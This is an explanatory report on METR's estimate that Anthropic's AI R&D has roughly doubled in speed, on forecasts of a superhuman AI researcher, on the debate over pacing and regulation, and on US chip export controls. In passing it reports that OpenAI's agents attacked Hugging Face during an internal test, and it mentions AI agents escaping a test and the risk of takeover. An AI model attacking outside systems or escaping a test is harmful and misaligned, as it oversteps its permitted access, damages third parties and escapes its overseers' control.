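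METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

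METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public with a rough estimate of the acceleration and very little evidence about its cause.

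Even so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. Anthropic had a reason to stay under two, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

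People outside the companies may also notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by the released models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The unreleased models make that hard to argue. Public tests are also nearing their limits. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview handled software tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, close to the most its tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

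### Why a doubling is larger than it sounds

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the two sources of model improvement, more training compute and better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

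Better methods in turn require researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

research output = √(work × experiment compute).

Tripling the output without more experiment compute would take nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher must be working about ten times as fast, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Cotra's estimate also assumes that output grows with the square root of work when experiment compute is fixed. If experiments matter less than that, a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

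### The decisive-lead argument

If better AI speeds up research, the company with the best AI should pull further ahead of its rivals. Anthropic and many China hawks apply this argument to countries. As Rhodium Group describes their case, the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute, because full self-improvement may be only months away and could give whoever reaches it first a decisive lead.

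Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and AI then makes the American company's research four times as fast. Over the next six months, the American company makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, while the Chinese company makes 6 months of progress, so the lead grows from 6 months of progress to 24. The Chinese company then reaches the stage at which the American one sped up, and it speeds up too.

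The gap in capability has quadrupled, but the rival is still only six months behind. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's data centres. Otherwise the rival reaches the same abilities six months later. The argument would be stronger if the multiplier kept rising, because the leader would pull further ahead before the rival could respond. At METR's estimate of about 2, a six-month lead would equal 12 months of progress at the old pace, which is valuable but hard to call decisive.

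Anthropic's own account of the future offers some support to doubters. The company writes that full self-improvement would not by itself imply an immediate change in industrial production, social organisation or markets. A country with the best AI could still have to wait for its factories to produce more.

### Experiments, chips and data

Speeding up most of a job often achieves less than people expect, because the rest takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that 80% of AI research can go ten times as fast and the other 20% cannot speed up. A project that took 100 days would now take 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest, or 28 in all, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the faster part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speedup could not exceed 5 times.

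At Anthropic, Claude has already produced code faster than people could review it, making review the bottleneck. The company responded with an automated reviewer. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. A bottleneck can therefore shrink once a company has a reason to work on it, so the fixed 20% in the illustration may be too pessimistic.

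Thomas Kwa, whose analysis others at METR dispute, has examined how work other than coding limits the benefit of faster coding. If that work takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportion, the amount of code can at most double. At Anthropic it rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code serves projects that nobody would have bothered with before. An example from Anthropic fits the second explanation. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer supervising it estimated would have taken a person four years.

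Chips are a harder limit to overcome. Researchers test ideas by training models, so an AI that came up with many more ideas would still need computers to test them. Anthropic expects that compute would limit the pace of progress if AI took over its own development completely, and it lists chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible constraints. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

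A lack of data could also slow AI's progress outside fields such as mathematics and programming. In those fields, a computer can check an answer at once, so a model can practise almost without limit. Other skills require feedback that takes years to arrive. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that no amount of intelligence can show what a drug does over decades of use. METR's doubling also applies only to clearly specified tasks.

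Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each needs 3 times as much work, the second takes 18 months, and self-improvement slows down even though every model is better than the one before. METR's figures suggest that AI is now improving faster than the problems are getting harder, but they cover only one year at one company, which is not much evidence that this will continue.

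### Copying

Rivals can also erase a lead by stealing the technology behind it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if an American company trained an AI in the near future that could replace its best researchers, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Christiano's remark about unsophisticated intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that this assessment is not alarmist.

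In the illustration of the six-month lead, suppose the Chinese company steals the recipe after two months and speeds up at once. By then the American company has made 8 months of progress and the Chinese company 2, so the gap stops growing at 12 months instead of 24. If the Chinese company steals the model itself, the gap closes almost completely, at least until the next model, though the company would still need enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. A country that hopes to win through self-improving AI therefore has a strong reason to secure its laboratories before it speeds them up, a conclusion that accelerationists worried about China could accept.

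### Forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, brought their forecasts forward on 10 November 2026. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Only months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected these systems soonest, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

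The forecasters get July or September 2027 from a simple projection of recent progress. They get late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their own productivity. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gives February 2027.

These results are less independent than they appear, since most of them rest on data from Anthropic, and the forecasters name METR's assessment as the largest single influence. They calculate that the assessment implies AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November, and they say they do not yet know why the model was wrong. A surprise that large is a good reason to change the forecast and to doubt the precision of the new one.

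Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, erred in the other direction. It described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates often, and during 2026 it moved them earlier. That spring, Kokotajlo moved his central date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

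### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

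Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a less dramatic picture. It reports that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close to the results on most tests, with hacking skills the main exception.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
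| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Survey median: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | Survey median: 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |

Much of the difference arises because the two comparisons cover different forecasters and different periods. The survey's forecasts ran only to the end of 2025, while several of Todd's largest errors were about 2026, when progress was faster. Neither comparison supports the common complaint that forecasters overhyped AI's abilities.

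Forecasts of AI progress were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, according to Todd, although formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

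Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. But *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that well-regarded forecasters have predicted AI's capabilities much better than politics and culture. The decisive-lead argument needs both kinds of prediction, because it draws a conclusion about the balance of power between countries from the speed of research.

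### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build useful products and people must reorganise their work around them, which takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, and they are not accelerationists. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI's failures, and they oppose drastic restrictions designed around superintelligence.

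Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the AI Futures Project's than the titles of the two groups' papers suggest. In a joint article in November 2025, they agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen that AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed a strong form of general intelligence in the near future. They also agreed that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be bad. The two groups disagreed mainly about whether either was likely to happen soon.

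The economy has so far adopted AI slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, though that was more than most forecasters had expected. But AI companies are an exception. Anthropic went from writing almost none of its code with Claude to more than 80% in little over a year, and it did not have to persuade cautious customers or wait for regulators. The argument that AI is a normal technology is therefore weakest inside AI companies, where self-improvement would happen.

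AI research can move fast while adoption stays slow, which is a problem for accelerationists because many of the benefits they promise depend on slow institutions. Amodei says a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he wants to shorten that. Cyberattacks don't need anyone's approval, and neither do groups of AI agents that have escaped from a test. If laboratories speed up but hospitals and regulators don't, some of the dangers could arrive years before the cures.

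## Whether anyone should slow development, and who decides

American AI companies largely decide for themselves how fast to develop their models. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes that decision more important. Proposals to reduce the companies' control over the pace range from ordinary lawsuits to a complete halt in development.

### From no new laws to a pause

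The main positions, from the least restrictive to the most, are:

1. No special rules. Huang's "We don’t need any new laws" is the plainest statement of this view.
2. Product liability. Courts make developers pay for harm their products cause. Sacks told AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Marshall, 2026, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*).
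3. Disclosure. Developers publish information about their models and the risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared this to "having a label on the side of the AI products you use", The Decoder reported.
4. Required testing. Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.
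5. Government power to block training. Lifland supports this as "better than trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits".
6. Speed limits. Amodei proposes a "waiting period" before a company may use a new model to build better ones.
7. A pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and concludes, "You need to stop the car!"

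These positions can be combined, and Amodei now holds all of them, from liability to speed limits. Anthropic reached that point quickly. Clark made his comparison with labels in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests and government power to block dangerous releases. In November he proposed extending that power to training runs inside a company, which Parekh calls "something close to a license to train".

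Not all accelerationists oppose restraint. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up the case for it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht, in *Failing the Future*, warns accelerationists that if they block every rule now, others will write harsher ones after a serious accident.

### The employee letter and Amodei's plan

The word "pacing" entered the debate through AI companies' own staff. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

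Amodei took up the phrase in September with a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side's compliance can be verified. The evaluators matter to all three steps because no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

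On 30 November Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, an internal use or a training run.
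- Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
- A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period has passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government moderates the pace of the whole industry by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security.

The attention to internal models is new and makes sense. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law limited to released products would not have covered them.

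The waiting period is the easiest of these to put numbers on. A company could go on doing research with its older models during a 90-day wait, so it would lose less than 90 days of progress. But each new generation would have to wait again, and the delays would add up. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait, if it began in January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

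Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about how to pace the whole industry. In September Amodei also considered capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, Parekh explains. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can check a cap by counting chips and hours, but a regulator applying a threshold must judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to keep such judgements from being contested. The cap is therefore easier to enforce, but it slows careful and careless companies alike. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that "no one knows" what pacing means in operation. Amodei's principles partly answer that complaint, though he leaves the thresholds to a future agency.

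### Amodei and the pause campaigners

Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he thinks it would also deprive people of great benefits. He thinks companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Leicht adds that a country that halts may have to start again later from a worse position.

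Häggström answers that a driver who cannot see the edge is in danger at any speed. He originally compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after Amodei announced in the November essay that Anthropic would adopt a waiting period of only 14 days. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the danger. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, which is little time to solve a problem that Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan for.

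The comparison with a car leaves out rivals. Unlike a driver, a country that stops may not be safe if another carries on. Lifland wants a pause to "buy time and signal seriousness to China" before negotiations. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

This proposal is more practical than an indefinite ban, but it would use up some of the American lead while diplomats negotiate. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a year of negotiations could erase the lead entirely. Within the United States, a pause looks more feasible than it did before November, which weakens Amodei's claim that it is infeasible. His own legislation would put inspectors in every frontier company and let the government stop a training run. Those powers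 are most of what a domestic pause would need, so the remaining difficulty is China.

### Sacks's reply

Sacks answered Amodei's September essay the same day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they should go ahead and slow down if they want to. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he said, was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected everything the companies wanted from the government in return. He told them to stop asking it to suspend antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding to restrain trade, "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed their request for an approval process, arguing that liability and market pressure already discipline them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also questioned METR's independence.

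Other Republicans in Washington took the same position that weekend. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, also ruled out a moratorium but said the federal government needed "a much bigger role", according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

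Sacks is right that nobody needs permission to slow down, and two companies have since done so without needing a new law. OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. The same day, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest.

His argument is weaker when he tells companies to "agree" while refusing them an antitrust waiver. Rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law, even though each is free to delay on its own. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Amodei claims only that "some forms of coordination" are legally difficult without government support. Saunders notes that Congress had already written the kind of antitrust bill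 the companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote on data centres' electricity costs instead.

Sacks has a good reason to be wary of a waiver, since companies allowed to agree to slow their research could also use their meetings to keep prices up. He also rejects a law limiting everyone to the same pace, which would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

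### What happens to a company that slows alone

Stanton reports that Amodei wants a law mainly because one careless company could endanger the public, however careful the others are. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 70 and the other earns 30. Suppose also that each company that races creates a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each company 100, for instance because customers lose trust in AI. Each racing company then reduces both companies' expected earnings by 10. The table shows one company's expected earnings.

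| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 50 | 20 |
| Company races | 60 | 30 |

The company gains 10 by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by slowing down together.

Liability could solve this without a regulator. If a company had to pay the public more than 100 in damages for an accident it caused, a 10% chance of paying would give it an expected loss greater than the 10 it gains by racing, so it would slow down. Marshall, who dislikes Sacks, agrees that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have spent 25 years leaving other people to bear the costs of their products.

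The European Union will soon rely more heavily on liability. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Amodei would hold companies responsible only for failing to take reasonable care, a looser standard than Europe's.

Liability works best when the harm is moderate and victims can prove who caused it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Liability works badly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no court can award damages after an AI takeover. In the example, a company that could pay no more than 50 would expect to lose only 5 by racing, so it would race. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Sacks can accept the arithmetic and still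 reject the regulation, because he thinks that kind of catastrophe is very unlikely.

The example also assumes that the market punishes a company for slowing down. The evidence from November supports Sacks more. Along with the delay, Anthropic announced that it was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, and that it would hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Parekh writes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that they jumped on the news.

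One morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence, though, and the sacrifice was small. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model suggests that the wait delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's voluntary wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. A company caught in a coordination problem would behave this way, taking minor precautions alone and leaving those that would set it back more until its rivals must take them too, but so would a company that cared only moderately about the risk.

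OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a version of the voluntary approach on 30 November. They wrote that companies should adopt common limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, and should raise those limits only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh points out that they proposed no role for government and no enforcement. Without either, a company would still gain by breaking the agreement.

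### The regulatory capture charge

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By March 2026 he allowed that the company might be acting from ideology instead. He still called the result capture, because a system of permits would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (reported by MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This later argument is better because it depends on what the rules would do, which people can check, rather than on what Amodei privately wants.

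Amodei replied in August that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training expenditure and apply only to the most advanced models (Shopifreaks, *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation*, 2026). That is a good answer for a start-up that builds a medical app or a small model, but a start-up that wants to challenge Anthropic would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious rival. The waiting period, however, would favour the challenger, because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and so would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead.

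Sacks made a more specific complaint in July, when he objected to labelling Chinese open-weight models as the product of intellectual property theft. He said the label would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and said that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). Anthropic does stand to gain if developers avoid cheap alternatives to Claude, and an exemption for small companies would not remove that advantage.

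Anthropic also has critics who want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent, because they will end up applying for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, and will depend on the industry if it pays them well. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have power because the law puts them inside banks.

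METR's experience supports part of this criticism, because Anthropic decided which of its evidence the public could see. But Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Giving evaluators a legal right to work inside a company would meet much of Karpf's objection, provided someone other than the company decides what the public may read.

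### Telling concern from self-interest

Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake, so showing that someone has a financial interest settles little. How people act when their interests conflict with their stated beliefs is more informative.

Anthropic passes some of these tests. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. He opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with safety rules. A large company that wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for both. But Karpf observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and the delay to the next model has done Anthropic little harm so far. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic believing its warnings and also wanting to beat its competitors.

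The July letter is better evidence of employees' views than of their employers'. More than 1,100 people asked for tools to slow the work they are paid to do. But a slowdown at every company would hurt them less than one at their own company alone, so they sacrificed less by signing than Coxon did by resigning.

Companies that oppose rules deserve the same scrutiny. On domestic regulation, Huang's opinions match Nvidia's interests. A cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, as Parekh notes, so Huang's opposition to one wouldn't show whether he had studied the risk carefully. His support for a rule that cost Nvidia sales would be better evidence that he had.

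An early target of Leading the Future, the accelerationist political fund, was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law. Leicht calls the law moderate and says Bores's proposals are within what many in the industry accept. A fund that objected only to excessive rules would have had little reason to start with him. Leicht suggests that the fund aimed to make politicians afraid to take up AI regulation at all.

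OpenAI's record is mixed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews the regulatory framework that OpenAI published in June and finds that OpenAI specified the limits on state laws "far more fully" than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess models. The limits on state laws, which would help OpenAI, were nearly ready for use, while policymakers would have to work out most of the provisions that would constrain it. But OpenAI also paused training in September, presumably to its own disadvantage. It told nobody outside the company for over two months, which suggests that publicity was not the motive.

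Sacks's refusal to grant an antitrust waiver fits a sincere belief in competition, since it denied two powerful companies something they wanted, but it would also suit investors in smaller AI companies. Anthropic appears somewhat more sincere than the companies that resist rules, mainly because it argues against legal protections that it could use. Neither Anthropic's sincerity nor Nvidia's interest in selling chips settles whether Anthropic's proposals or Huang's views are right.

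### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but some states have. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has a similar law. A federal law on the same subject could override these state laws, which is called pre-emption.

Lawfare sets out the best argument for it. Companies do not train a separate model for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. California legislators would in effect be governing people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. The Supreme Court has allowed some effects of this kind. In 2023 it upheld a California law on how farmers in any state must keep pigs if they want to sell the pork in California. Lawfare argues that the facts of that case do not apply to AI.

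Accelerationists first sought what Leicht calls "empty" pre-emption, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. In 2025 their allies in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump later signed an executive order meant to curtail state laws, but an order cannot repeal them, and both Republican-led and Democratic-led states kept legislating. In 2026 accelerationists began calling for a national framework instead of a moratorium.

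Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety. Under a bill from Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, a federal centre would identify the industry's best safety practices, and a model that met them for a given risk would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. The bill is attractive because companies would compete to be safe, but Amodei objects to this kind of liability shield.

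Broad federal pre-emption should worry Sacks too, because American product liability is mostly state law, and overriding it would weaken the discipline that he says makes an approval process unnecessary. His position is consistent only if pre-emption stops states from writing special rules for AI but leaves injured people free to sue.

By early December 2026 the supporters of pre-emption were in a weaker position. No federal law had displaced the state laws, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterms. They take control in January, and their Senate leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. Any bill needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia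 University, told Stanton he expects a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

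## What US chip export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. It relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch control exports that could harm national security. Officials have both tightened and loosened the chip rules under this law without needing a vote in Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Most of them require the seller to get a licence before a sale rather than banning the sale outright, and BIS separately sets a policy on how readily to grant licences. A change in that policy can allow or block sales to China even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

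### How a control works

BIS scores a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip can do more calculations a second with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the numbers' length in bits corrects for that. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does twice as many operations and gets the same score. The main threshold is 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. BIS also looks at performance relative to the chip's area, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by selling several small, fast chips in place of a large one.

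Suppose an American company wants to send 1,000 H200s to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, the shipment goes through these steps:

1. The seller classifies the chip. At 15,800 the H200 is far above the threshold, so the controls apply.
2. The seller checks the destination. A Malaysian-owned buyer needed no licence in practice before November, but it needs one now.
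3. The seller checks the buyer against the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. It must also find out who owns the buyer, because the rules treat a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.
4. The seller asks who will use the chips. Together they score 15.8 million. If the operator plans to rent more than 12 million of that to Chinese companies, the sale needs a licence for this reason too.
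5. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant will almost certainly lose. Under "case-by-case" review it has a real chance, and BIS may attach conditions.
6. The duties continue after delivery. If the operator later resells the chips, or starts renting many of them to a Chinese company, it may need a new licence even though the chips never leave the building.

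BIS can inspect foreign sites, fine companies and cut them off from American exports. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations, which carry up to 20 years in prison. Much of the system still depends on sellers to find out who their customers are, and customers who intend to break the rules have a reason to lie.

### Chips, chipmaking machines and remote access

US export controls cover both finished processors and the machines a Chinese factory would need to make its own. The equipment controls depend much more on other governments than the chip controls do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The US foreign direct product rule applies American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Using that rule against allies' companies causes friction, so the United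 States has usually tried to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls.

Remote access means renting computing power on chips in another country. An engineer in Beijing can train a model on a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, without any chip entering China. For years the controls restricted the movement of chips but not most renting. The three kinds of control have to work together because a Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may be able to rent one or buy a Chinese substitute.

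### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS issued the first rules, covering AI chips and the equipment for making them, on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it was fast at both calculation and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange criterion, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

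In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing worldwide in tiers, with few restrictions on close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. It also controlled some models' weights (their trained parameters). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments protested, and that in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026.

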